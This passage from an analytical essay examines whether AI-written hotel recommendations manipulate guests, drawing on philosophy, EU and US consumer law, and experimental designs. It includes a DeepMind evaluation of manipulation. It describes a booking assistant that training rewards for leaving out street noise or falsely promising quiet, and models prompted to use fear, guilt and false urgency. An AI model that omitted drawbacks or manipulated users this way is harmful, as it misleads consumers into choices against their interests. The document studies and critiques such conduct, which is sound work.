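A second argument concerns sincerity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political theorist Keith Dowding holds that in ideal democratic persuasion, nobody appeals to emotions they don't share. A language model that writes "How lovely that you are planning a trip!" would fail this test if it feels no delight. El-Sayed and colleagues make the related argument that AI systems have no emotions or bonds with people, so friendly behaviour that suggests otherwise always carries a risk of deception.

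The sincerity test seems too strict for hotel descriptions. A printed welcome card misleads nobody, even though it has no feelings either. Insincerity matters when readers take the enthusiasm as testimony. For example, "I just adore this place!" might suggest that the assistant has stayed at the hotel, when it hasn't.

A warm tone is fitting only if the hotel has the quality the text praises and the enthusiasm is in proportion to that quality. "A good breakfast awaits you" is fitting if the breakfast is good. The description of a hotel with 3.4 stars should not sound like that of one with 4.8. Fit also depends on the reader, since "You'll love waking up here" may be roughly true for a heavy sleeper and badly wrong for a light one.

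The greeting in version B is a special case because it isn't about the hotel. Guests can reasonably feel pleased about a trip even if the hotel is on a loud street. Their pleasure becomes misplaced only if it affects their opinion of the hotel, as research on mood suggests it might. If a site greets every guest in the same way, the greeting can't steer anyone from one hotel to another, though it might make guests readier to book something. But if a site used a warm tone only for the hotels that paid the highest commission, guests would reasonably take the difference in warmth for a difference in quality, even if every sentence were true.

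### Can software manipulate without meaning to?

Several of these definitions require intention. Susser and colleagues include it, arguing that people expect accidental influences on their choices but do not expect somebody to be meddling with them. Whether a language model has intentions is controversial, and the company that runs it may never have read what it writes.

Suppose a booking site trains its assistant by rewarding it for bookings, and nobody mentions noise. Descriptions that happen to omit the noise lead to more bookings, so training makes omissions more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar algorithm and lists several possible verdicts. Manipulation may not require an intention, or it may require one, in which case the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers say that such software manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like".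 Others fault the designers for taking too little care.

Looking at the designer gives us someone to hold responsible. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person manipulates if they aim to get someone to do something and are reckless about how they achieve it. A site that rewards bookings and never checks the descriptions seems to qualify. Susser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through their concept of manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

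The Pinterest caption that left out the syringes showed that careful designers can still produce misleading text. A designer who has read about this problem has reason to expect it, even though the first designer to meet it might not have.

The training objective offers another place to look. In a framework that El-Sayed and colleagues mention, Carroll and colleagues (2023) characterise manipulation by AI systems through four aspects: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For the booking assistant, the four might come down to these questions:

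- **Incentives.** Does training reward the assistant for leaving out the noise?
- **Intent.** Does the assistant behave as if it were pursuing that reward? It would be telling if the assistant mentioned noise at hotels it had no reason to sell, but not at the one it was promoting.
- **Covertness.** Could guests realise that something is missing?
- **Harm.** Do light sleepers end up in rooms they would have refused?

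Investigators can study all four without deciding whether the software has a mind. But an incentive alone proves little. If the site also deducted points for cancellations and complaints, the same training might teach the assistant to warn light sleepers.

Finally, one can judge a description only by its effect on the user, whatever the cause. If guests come away believing that a noisy street is quiet, the description is defective, whoever or whatever wrote it. This effect is often the easiest thing to measure, but measuring it doesn't distinguish manipulation from an honest mistake, since a clerk who ticks the wrong box in the hotel's database misleads guests as badly as a liar does.

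The three approaches are compatible because they help with different decisions. The effect on guests is enough reason for the site to correct the text. The training objective helps predict whether the assistant will do the same with the next hotel, and what the designers knew affects how much blame they deserve.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" as an umbrella term that covers rational persuasion and manipulation. They define both by what a generative system's output is likely to do, so neither definition requires the system to have intentions. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to change the same things, but it must also meet two further conditions:

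1. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
2. It does so in ways likely to undermine or degrade a person's decision-making.

They also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from how the influence works, and outcome harm comes from its results. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. Rational persuasion doesn't involve process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. In their example, someone gives another person good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, and neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

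The hotel provides a case for each combination.

| | The stay goes well | The stay goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational persuasion** | A heavy sleeper reads the accurate description, books and enjoys the breakfast | A guest reads the accurate description, books and falls ill from an undetected fault in the kitchen |
| **Manipulation** | A heavy sleeper believes the false "quiet street" and never notices the traffic | A light sleeper believes the false "quiet street" and lies awake |

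El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because a company can look for it before knowing who will read a text. Outcomes vary too much from person to person to be assessed that early. Persuading people to count calories, for instance, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

It is less certain that manipulation always damages autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence of a loss of autonomy and can't infer it from the definition of manipulation. If the heavy sleeper who never notices the traffic is still autonomous, we need another explanation of what was wrong with the lie. The philosopher Claudia Mills suggests one, which is that manipulators will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it moves the person.

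El-Sayed and colleagues also rank the ways AI systems persuade by their risk of process harm. Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as threats and fearmongering, rank highest. Building trust, which includes politeness and flattery, and altering how people see their choices, which includes framing and cherry-picking, rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because offering someone the sound reasons that matter most to them does no harm in itself. They concede that the ranking is imprecise, and that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since one conversation often contains both.

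The e-book experiment shows why the middle of the ranking deserves attention. Those chatbots relied mainly on uneven descriptions, so a company that screened them only for lies and threats would have found little wrong.

### Verdicts on the four hotel descriptions

The table applies each account to the four versions. The verdicts are extrapolations, since none of these philosophers wrote about this hotel.

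| Account | A: neutral, all the facts | B: warm, all the facts | C: warm, noise left out | D: warm, "quiet" street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Only if the site counts on guests not noticing what the warmth does | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, if deliberate |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Any influence that bypasses reasoning | No | Yes, if the greeting affects bookings | No | No |
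| Trickery (Noggle) | No | Only if the writer wants guests to like the hotel more than it deserves | Yes, if the writer means to hide the noise | Yes, if the writer knows about the noise |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | No, if an honest writer would have written the same | No, if an honest writer would have kept the greeting | Yes, if the site omits the noise because that sells | Yes, if the site says "quiet" because that sells |
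| Exploited weakness | No | Only if the warmth targets, say, lonely guests | Yes, if trusting that sellers mention serious drawbacks is a weakness | Yes, if lacking information is a weakness |
| Likely effect on the decision (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | Only if the warmth makes guests decide worse | Yes, if the noise matters to guests | Yes |

The verdicts on the false "quiet street" claim are the same in every row but one, and that exception is a good reason to reject the idea that manipulation must bypass reasoning. Under accounts that require intention, an honest error is not manipulation, but leaving the text up after learning of the error is.

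Omission is slightly less clear-cut because every description leaves something out, and guests don't expect to read about the colour of the carpets. Leaving out the noise is different because many guests would choose another hotel if they knew about it. Version C leaves out nothing important to a heavy sleeper, but light sleepers will see it too if the site shows it to everyone.

The verdict on Version B is conditional in almost every row, and the conditions differ. They include what the site expects guests to notice, what the writer wants, and whether guests actually make worse decisions. Two booking sites could therefore publish the same greeting while only one of them manipulates its guests. Klenk makes this point about language in general. The words alone aren't enough to tell whether "You promised to give it to me!" is part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

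Some philosophers would call the greeting manipulation without thinking any worse of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen holds that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly is manipulation, but also a normal and valuable part of social life. On that view, calling a greeting manipulation doesn't establish whether it does any harm, which has to be judged for each greeting.

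### Persuasion that people know about

The accounts also differ on cases where a company admits what it is doing. A site might print above version B, "We earn more if you book this hotel, and we have tried to make it sound inviting." On the hidden-influence account, little or no manipulation remains, because guests know who is influencing them, how and why. On Klenk's account, the notice changes nothing by itself, because it doesn't alter why the site chose the wording. For Noggle, whether the text is still manipulative depends on whether guests still think better of the hotel than it deserves.

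In the e-book experiment, most readers still chose a promoted book when they had a warning and a label, so the dispute is about more than words. If disclosure turns manipulation into legitimate persuasion, a label can make a sales technique legitimate even though the technique keeps most of its effect.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reasonably reply that the label disclosed only the payment, so the chatbot's one-sided criticism was still hidden and still manipulation by their definition. The same goes for version C, since guests who read a notice about commission still wouldn't know about the traffic.

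### A green nudge that leaves guests satisfied

Most of the accounts don't mention good intentions or happy customers, so under those accounts neither one settles whether a text manipulates. Suppose a booking site promotes hotels with solar heating in one of the two ways that worked for Halimeh and colleagues, by describing the benefit of the guest's choice or by appealing to a social norm. Everything the site writes is true, and the guests enjoy their stay.

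There is no sign that the outcome harms users here, so any objection has to concern the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The friends who posted the articles about alcohol helped the person they manipulated. In *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), Klenk likewise notes that AI systems may pursue better health or learning by manipulative means.

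The sentence "By staying here, you help to cut emissions from heating" counts as legitimate persuasion on most accounts. It gives a real reason that some guests care about, and its purpose is obvious. If the solar panels do cut emissions, guests who feel pleased to be helping have good reason to feel that way. The sentence would no longer count as legitimate on those accounts if it exaggerated the panels' effect.

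"Most travellers choose a hotel with solar heating" is harder to defend, even if it is true. The state of Minnesota used a similar message when it told residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, to encourage the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues call that message plausibly manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues classify statements about what most people do as social conformity pressure, one of the manipulative strategies near the top of their ranking. Yet the hotel sentence can also be useful evidence. It might reasonably reassure a guest who worries that solar-heated hotels have cold showers.

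Designers have to describe the heating somehow, so they can't avoid influencing guests, but that doesn't justify every kind of influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, designers can choose whether to influence guests with a fact about the solar panels or with a remark about other travellers that they picked only because it works.

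## Where does the law draw the line?

In the European Union and the United States, the legality of a recommendation depends mainly on what it leads people to believe, and very little on how warm it sounds. A hotel recommendation can breach consumer law by describing a noisy street as quiet or by failing to mention the noise. A friendly greeting is almost always lawful. The EU also specifically bans manipulation by AI systems, which could in principle cover appeals to mood, but the ban applies only where significant harm is likely, and a disappointing hotel room seldom causes such harm.

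### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to ban AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but did not change the wording on manipulation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

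For a booking site that uses an AI system to write its descriptions, the ban has four elements, and all of them must be present:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
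4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads each element. The guidelines are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so a court could read the Act differently.

The Commission interprets "techniques" broadly. Its examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, or drawing attention to one thing to stop people noticing another. A long passage about the breakfast might qualify if it is meant to keep readers from noticing a brief mention of the street. The Commission's examples of purposefully manipulative techniques include background sounds or images that alter someone's mood. A cheerful greeting is a much milder way of altering mood.

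Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate answers that use them highly. Incidental manipulative behaviour doesn't count, provided the developer has taken suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The false "quiet street" in version D seems to fit this definition, but the Commission makes an allowance for language models that occasionally invent facts. Such errors may fall outside the ban if the developer has warned users about them and built in safeguards, and if nobody uses the system for sensitive matters such as health. A single false claim that a street is quiet might therefore be excused, but it would be harder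 to excuse an assistant that has learned to promise quiet to everyone who asks for it because that brings in bookings.

The second and third elements require a substantial effect on how people decide. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and, where relevant, how the system might affect one's own behaviour. Regulators don't have to prove that a particular guest changed their mind, only that the technique was likely to have this effect. They normally consider an average member of the group concerned, but can consider a specific person if the system closely tailors its messages to that person.

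A light sleeper who doesn't know about the noise can't make an informed decision about the hotel. A guest who reads the warm version B has all the facts, so a regulator would have to show that the warmth seriously impaired the guest's judgment. That would be very hard to show, because experiments that varied only the tone mostly found no measurable effect on choices.

### Why a bad night is not enough

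The harm has to be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it has to be significant. The European Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. Self-harm and the loss of someone's savings qualify, but bruises and temporary discomfort generally do not. A night of traffic noise is temporary discomfort, and the price of the room is a small loss to most travellers.

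Many small losses probably don't add up to a significant one. If 100,000 guests each waste €120, the total is €12 million, and the Commission does take into account how many people are affected. But it also wants the effect on each person to be material and significant. On that reading, the number of people affected adds to the severity only when the harm to each is already serious.

Warm wording could reach the threshold if more were at stake. The AI Act also bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. That ban doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting loneliness may fall under the general ban on manipulation. An affectionate travel assistant that talked a lonely widower into spending his savings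 on cruises might therefore be illegal. But the Commission does not object to a companion app merely because a humanlike manner makes it more appealing and keeps people using it.

### Appeals to emotion

The AI Act does not prohibit lawful persuasion, and advertising is not manipulative in itself. The Commission does not use emotional appeal to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. It says persuasion may appeal to feelings as well as reason, as long as the system is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people make up their own minds.

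It matters more whether the company hides what it is doing and whether it acts at the customer's expense. The Commission calls it persuasion when a company analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge in order to help them, and manipulation when it secretly infers their emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

Version B gives accurate information and hides nothing about the hotel, but hardly any hotel description explains what the software is trying to achieve. A text can fall short of the Commission's description of good persuasion without being illegal, because it may still lack most of the elements the ban requires.

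Using a technique openly doesn't always make it lawful. The ban can extend to influence that people notice but can't resist, and the Commission accepts that a chatbot may still deceive people who have seen a notice. This fits the modest effect of labels in the e-book experiment. Article 50 of the Act separately requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but not to reveal which hotels pay the most commission. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Cobalt, confirms that the disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

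### Consumer law does not require serious harm

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a more promising route for our light sleeper. It covers what businesses tell consumers, and what they leave out, when promoting or selling something, and each EU country has written it into national law. Unlike the AI Act, it has no threshold of significant harm. A misleading text breaches the directive if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made.

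The EU's Court of Justice interprets "decision" broadly. In a 2013 case about a supermarket leaflet advertising a cheap laptop, it held that deciding to enter the shop counted as one. Opening a hotel's booking page might count for the same reason, so a regulator may not need to wait for a booking.

Article 6 of the directive bans false information, and good faith is no defence. Another case from 2013 concerned an Austrian travel agency whose brochure said that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The agency had good reason to believe this because the hotels had agreed to it in writing, but they broke the agreement. The court held that the claim could still be an unfair practice. A booking site that published version D would be in a similar position. It might argue under the AI Act that the model's error was unintended, but that wouldn't make the description lawful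 under the directive.

The same article covers true statements whose overall presentation is likely to deceive, and Article 7 covers the omission of information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Version C could breach either, depending on how much the noise matters to an ordinary guest and where else the guest would learn of it. The site could argue that a reasonably careful person looks at the reviews, which are one click away, and that a rating of 3.4 should make anyone suspect some drawback. That defence is plausible for a short description in a list of fifty hotels, but much weaker if the guest asked the assistant for somewhere quiet and got version C in reply.

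The average consumer is a legal benchmark, so nobody has to show that a given percentage of guests were misled. This hypothetical person is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases may impair their decisions. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and asks lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online.

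Article 5(3) of the directive also protects the "common and legitimate advertising practice" of making exaggerated claims, or claims that nobody is meant to take literally, such as "The friendliest breakfast in the universe." "How lovely that you are planning a trip!" hardly needs this protection, because it makes no claim about the hotel.

### Interfaces, rankings and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

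Article 25 of the Digital Services Act adds little protection against misleading hotel descriptions aimed at consumers. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. Those practices include such hotel descriptions.

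The Act's rules on recommender systems cover the choice of items, not the text beside them. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those criteria. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A site could comply by explaining that it ranks hotels by price, location and past bookings, and still describe every hotel too favourably.

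Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the scope and enforcement of the Digital Services Act are not enough to prevent harm from manipulative design. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 that would widen the rules. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it before it becomes law, and it would apply twelve months after it entered into force.

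The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and keep the substance of the old rules. The main new rule for recommendation text is Article 10, which would ban all traders, not only platforms, from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban has no threshold of significant harm. In some cases the Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

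It is unclear whether Article 10 would cover an assistant's choice of words. The word "interface" suggests buttons, menus and countdown clocks, but in a chat most of the interface is the conversation. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the proposal addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say that whether it is adequate for AI agents needs more thought. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal's article on advertising.

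### The American test for deception

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The main federal rule is a 1914 statute that now prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a text is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains a statement or omission that is likely to mislead.
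2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. When a company aims a message at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. So if an assistant tailors its text and promises a quiet street only to guests who asked for quiet, the FTC would judge the promise by how a reasonable guest in that group would understand it. The promise is also plainly material to those guests.

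Omissions are less straightforward in American law than in European law. American law distinguishes half-truths, where silence makes something else in the text misleading, from pure silence. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the FTC decided that the manufacturer had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn drivers adequately. To show that version C is deceptive, a regulator would have to argue that recommending the hotel and praising its breakfast implies that the hotel has no serious drawback. That argument is strong if the user asked about noise and weaker if the hotel appears in a general list.

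The FTC's statement also permits puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Context can remove this protection. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that a pizza chain's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery by itself but became a misleading factual claim beside advertisements comparing the chain's sauce and dough with a rival's. The chain still won because the rival hadn't proved that the claim affected what people bought. "A wonderful breakfast" is likewise puffery unless the assistant adds that it is better than the breakfast at the hotel next door.

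The FTC's endorsement guides call for disclosure when a recommendation appears independent but the speaker has a connection with the seller that readers wouldn't expect. A hotel's own chatbot obviously speaks for the hotel, but a general assistant paid to recommend the hotel would need to disclose the payment.

The FTC's recent actions on AI don't settle how it would treat favourable descriptions. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, when independent tests had put the figure at 53 per cent. In September it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to report on how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. In December it withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, whose software could write detailed customer reviews from very little input. A rule in force since October 2024 bans fake customer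 reviews, including those written by AI, but an honest attempt to summarise real reviews is not a fake review.

Quan and Shen's suggestion that overly positive summaries may be deceptive would therefore have to meet the general test. Meeting that test requires evidence of what readers believe about a hotel after reading its summary, which a sentiment score doesn't measure.

### The four hotel descriptions under each law

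These verdicts assume an ordinary booking by an adult with no special vulnerability.

| Version | AI Act's ban on manipulation | EU consumer law | US deception test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neutral, all the facts | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| B: warm, all the facts | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| C: warm, noise left out | Very probably lawful, because the harm is too small | Unlawful if the average guest needs to know about the noise and is unlikely to find out | Unlawful if the text implies that there is no serious drawback |
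| D: warm, "quiet" street | Very probably lawful, for the same reason | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The law is more lenient towards version B than some philosophical accounts are, because legality doesn't depend on what the site hoped to achieve with the warm tone. The law is stricter towards an honest mistake in version D than accounts that require intention are.

### Should a trusted assistant be allowed to exaggerate?

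The law tolerates slogans because people recognise and discount them. Some would argue that it should not extend the same tolerance to personal assistants. A hotel poster that says "You'll love waking up here" is addressed to everybody, so nobody thinks the hotel has looked into their sleeping habits. But when an assistant that remembers a guest's complaint about traffic last spring writes the same sentence, the guest can reasonably take it as a prediction based on evidence, and such a prediction can mislead.

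People may also be more inclined to believe a chatbot than a page of text. Zinke-Wehlmann, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviewed 28 studies of chatbots and manipulative design. In one, people found a news chatbot more trustworthy and persuasive than equivalent static articles, and were significantly more likely to adopt a biased account from the chatbot. If this also holds for shopping, exaggeration that would be harmless on a poster could mislead people in a chat. The evidence that it does is thin, however, since the neutral chatbot in the e-book experiment had no clear advantage over a search page.

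The reply is that the law needs no special rule for assistants, because it already takes into account how people understand the words. Puffery is lawful only if consumers don't take it seriously. If guests reasonably read "You'll love waking up here" as advice based on their own history, it isn't puffery, and a regulator can treat it as a misleading claim. A blanket rule would also restrict a lot of harmless text. If companies had to justify every "lovely" and "delightful", they would have their assistants write like version A, and guests would lose some pleasant prose without learning anything more about the street.

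This reply seems right about greetings and adjectives, but predictions are harder to regulate than it implies. A regulator can show how people understand a slogan by testing it on a few hundred of them, but a personalised sentence may have had only one reader, and its meaning depends on everything that reader had told the assistant. One remedy would be to presume that any statement about how an item will suit a particular user is a factual claim, and to expect the company to have grounds for it. "You'll sleep well here" would then need some support in the guest reviews, while "How lovely that you are planning a trip!" would need none.

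## How can a system be tested, and what protects users?

Researchers can test whether a recommendation text misleads people by asking how much they expect to like an item, then asking how much they like it after trying it. If the researchers also assign warm and neutral texts at random, they can tell whether tone contributes to the misleading effect. None of the tone experiments described above combined these steps. Some evidence supports several safeguards, but most are aimed at false statements and would miss a true description that omits a drawback, such as a noisy street.

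### Expectation and experience

The computer scientists Bilgic and Mooney proposed the oldest useful measure in 2005. As Tintarev and Masthoff describe it, a user rates an item after reading the explanation, tries the item, and rates it again:

error = rating after reading − rating after trying

The error is positive if the text oversold the item to that user and negative if it undersold it. Suppose four guests read version C of the hotel description, which leaves out the noise, and rate the hotel from 1 to 7.

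| Guest | After reading | After staying | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sleeper | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Heavy sleeper | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Breakfast lover | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Business traveller | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The average error is +1 point, so the text oversold the hotel overall. But the average would be zero if a text oversold the hotel to half its readers and undersold it equally to the rest, even though it misled everyone. Researchers therefore also average the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs, which gives 2 points here.

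Tintarev and Masthoff used both averages in an experiment where 47 people rated digital cameras on a seven-point scale. Some saw a bar chart of customer ratings, some saw each camera's price, brand and type, and some saw the three features they had said mattered most to them.

| Explanation | Average error | Average size of error | Readers' rating of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | −0.77 | 1.77 | 2.83 |
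| Same three features for everyone | −0.78 | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| Features chosen for the reader | −1.08 | 1.88 | 3.27 |

People liked the tailored explanations significantly more than the standard ones but judged the cameras significantly less accurately with them. The tailored text also made people more willing to form an opinion. They declined to give a first rating in 1.6 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent for the standard features. A company that chose its explanations by user preference would have picked the least accurate of the three.

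All three texts seem to undersell the cameras, but participants never used one. They "tried" each camera by reading its Amazon reviews, and 326 of the 370 reviews were favourable. If the reviews were too favourable, the second ratings were too high, and a text that oversold a camera could have looked accurate. Bilgic and Mooney had also used online reviews as a substitute for reading books. In their last experiment, Tintarev and Masthoff had people watch short films instead, but testing holidays this way would be impractical.

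If a shop surveys only its buyers, it will find them somewhat disappointed on average even if the text was fair, because the people who buy an item tend to be those who expected the most of it. The shop can account for this by comparing two texts for the same item, since buyers will have some disappointment of this kind with either text.

### A test of tone

A fair test of tone compares two texts that give the same facts. For the hotel, it would go like this:

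1. Choose hotels of varied quality, including poor ones, and establish the facts about each from records and guest reviews.
2. Write a neutral and a warm description of each hotel, with the same facts in the same order and at about the same length. Have other people list every claim in one version or the other, and rewrite any pair whose lists differ.
3. Assign each user to one version at random, and keep the price, photographs and ranking the same.
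4. Count the bookings.
5. Before the stay, tell a random half of the guests in each group how and why the company wrote the description, and offer to cancel the booking free of charge. Offer the other half the same free cancellation without the explanation.
6. After the stay, ask the guests to rate the hotel, and record complaints and refunds.

Telling only half the guests in the fifth step shows how many cancel because of what they learned and how many would have cancelled anyway.

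The company can't rely on readers to check the facts. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations that a language model had written from different amounts of information. For one set, the model was given no information about what the viewer had watched or how the recommender worked, so anything it wrote about either was invented. People gave this set the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5. They gave the lowest, 3.12, to one-sentence explanations based on the recommender's actual reasoning. The raters were considering somebody else's viewing history, so they were less likely than a real user to notice an invented taste. Fourteen language models that rated the same explanations didn't reliably detect the inventions either.

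People also tended to give longer explanations higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46), which may account for part of the preference for the invented ones. If the warm hotel description were twice as long as the neutral one, nobody could tell whether its warmth or its length had led people to book the room.

### How many guests would it take?

The rule of thumb for sample sizes has a version for percentages:

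n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here n is the number of people who read each version, p is the average acceptance rate and δ is the difference to detect. For a rise from 40 to 45 per cent, this gives

16 × 0.425 × 0.575/0.05² ≈ 1,560

people per version. A large booking site could recruit that many easily, but few academic experiments on tone have come close.

Finding out whether the extra guests were happy takes more people, because most guests would have booked anyway. Of every 45 bookings after the warm text, 40 would also have followed the neutral one, so only one guest in nine is there because of the tone. Researchers can't identify these guests individually, but they can work out their average satisfaction:

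satisfaction of the extra guests = (0.45 × average in the warm group − 0.40 × average in the neutral group)/0.05

This assumes that the warm text put nobody off and didn't change how the other guests felt about their stay. Suppose guests rate the hotel an average of 5.0 out of 7 in the warm group and 5.2 in the neutral group. The extra guests' average is then (2.25 − 2.08)/0.05 = 3.4, so they had a distinctly worse time even though the group averages differ by only 0.2. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting that difference takes about 900 bookings per version, or some 2,100 readers.

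### Reading the results

| Bookings after the warm text | Extra guests after their stay | When told about the wording | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | There are none | Few cancel | Harmless appeal |
| More | As happy as the others | Few cancel | Useful persuasion |
| More | Less happy than the others | Few or many cancel | Manipulation, on accounts that go by the effect on the decision |
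| More | As happy as the others | Many cancel | A doubtful method, but no visible harm from the outcome |
| Fewer | There are none | Few cancel | The warmth put people off |

Both versions mention the noise, so if the extra guests were unhappy, that would suggest the pleasant tone had manipulated them. They had all the facts but booked a room that didn't suit them, and they would not have booked it after reading the same facts in plain words. An honest error in the hotel's database couldn't explain that difference.

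The test isn't enough for philosophers who define manipulation by the influencer's purpose. They would also want to know why the company kept the warm version, and its internal records are a better source for that than its guests. A result of "no change" wouldn't rule out a small effect, because a test with 1,560 readers per version could easily miss a rise of one percentage point.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

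*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger evaluation of manipulation in general. In it, Google DeepMind researchers describe nine studies of the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. The health task was the closest to a product recommendation because participants chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with milder side effects.

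Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. They then had chances to act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. They learned about the subject in one of three ways:

- **Cards.** They turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side.
- **Hidden goal.** They exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had instructions to argue for one side but not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
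- **Explicit manipulation.** They talked to the model in the same way, but its instructions told it to use particular manipulative cues.

A second language model searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave the hidden goal but did not call for manipulation.

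More than three times as many cues seldom produced more change, however.

| Subject | Conversation compared with cards | Explicit manipulation compared with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or switched their opinion, and more agreed to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened or switched their opinion, and more invested part of their bonus | More people strengthened their opinion, but no other significant difference |
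| Health | More people switched, but only after explicit manipulation; after a hidden goal, fewer strengthened their opinion | More people switched |

In the supplement task, neither kind of conversation made people significantly more willing to give up money for a trial. That suggests some resistance when a product is involved, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that the cards in this task were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they appeared to be reviews from a focus group, so the model may have done poorly only by comparison.

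People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to when it cast doubt on their surroundings or disparaged other people. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of cues they examined. The model may also have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

Testers can't tell from a count of manipulative phrases whether a recommender's text is harmless or whether it succeeds in influencing users. Results from one country also may not hold in another. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

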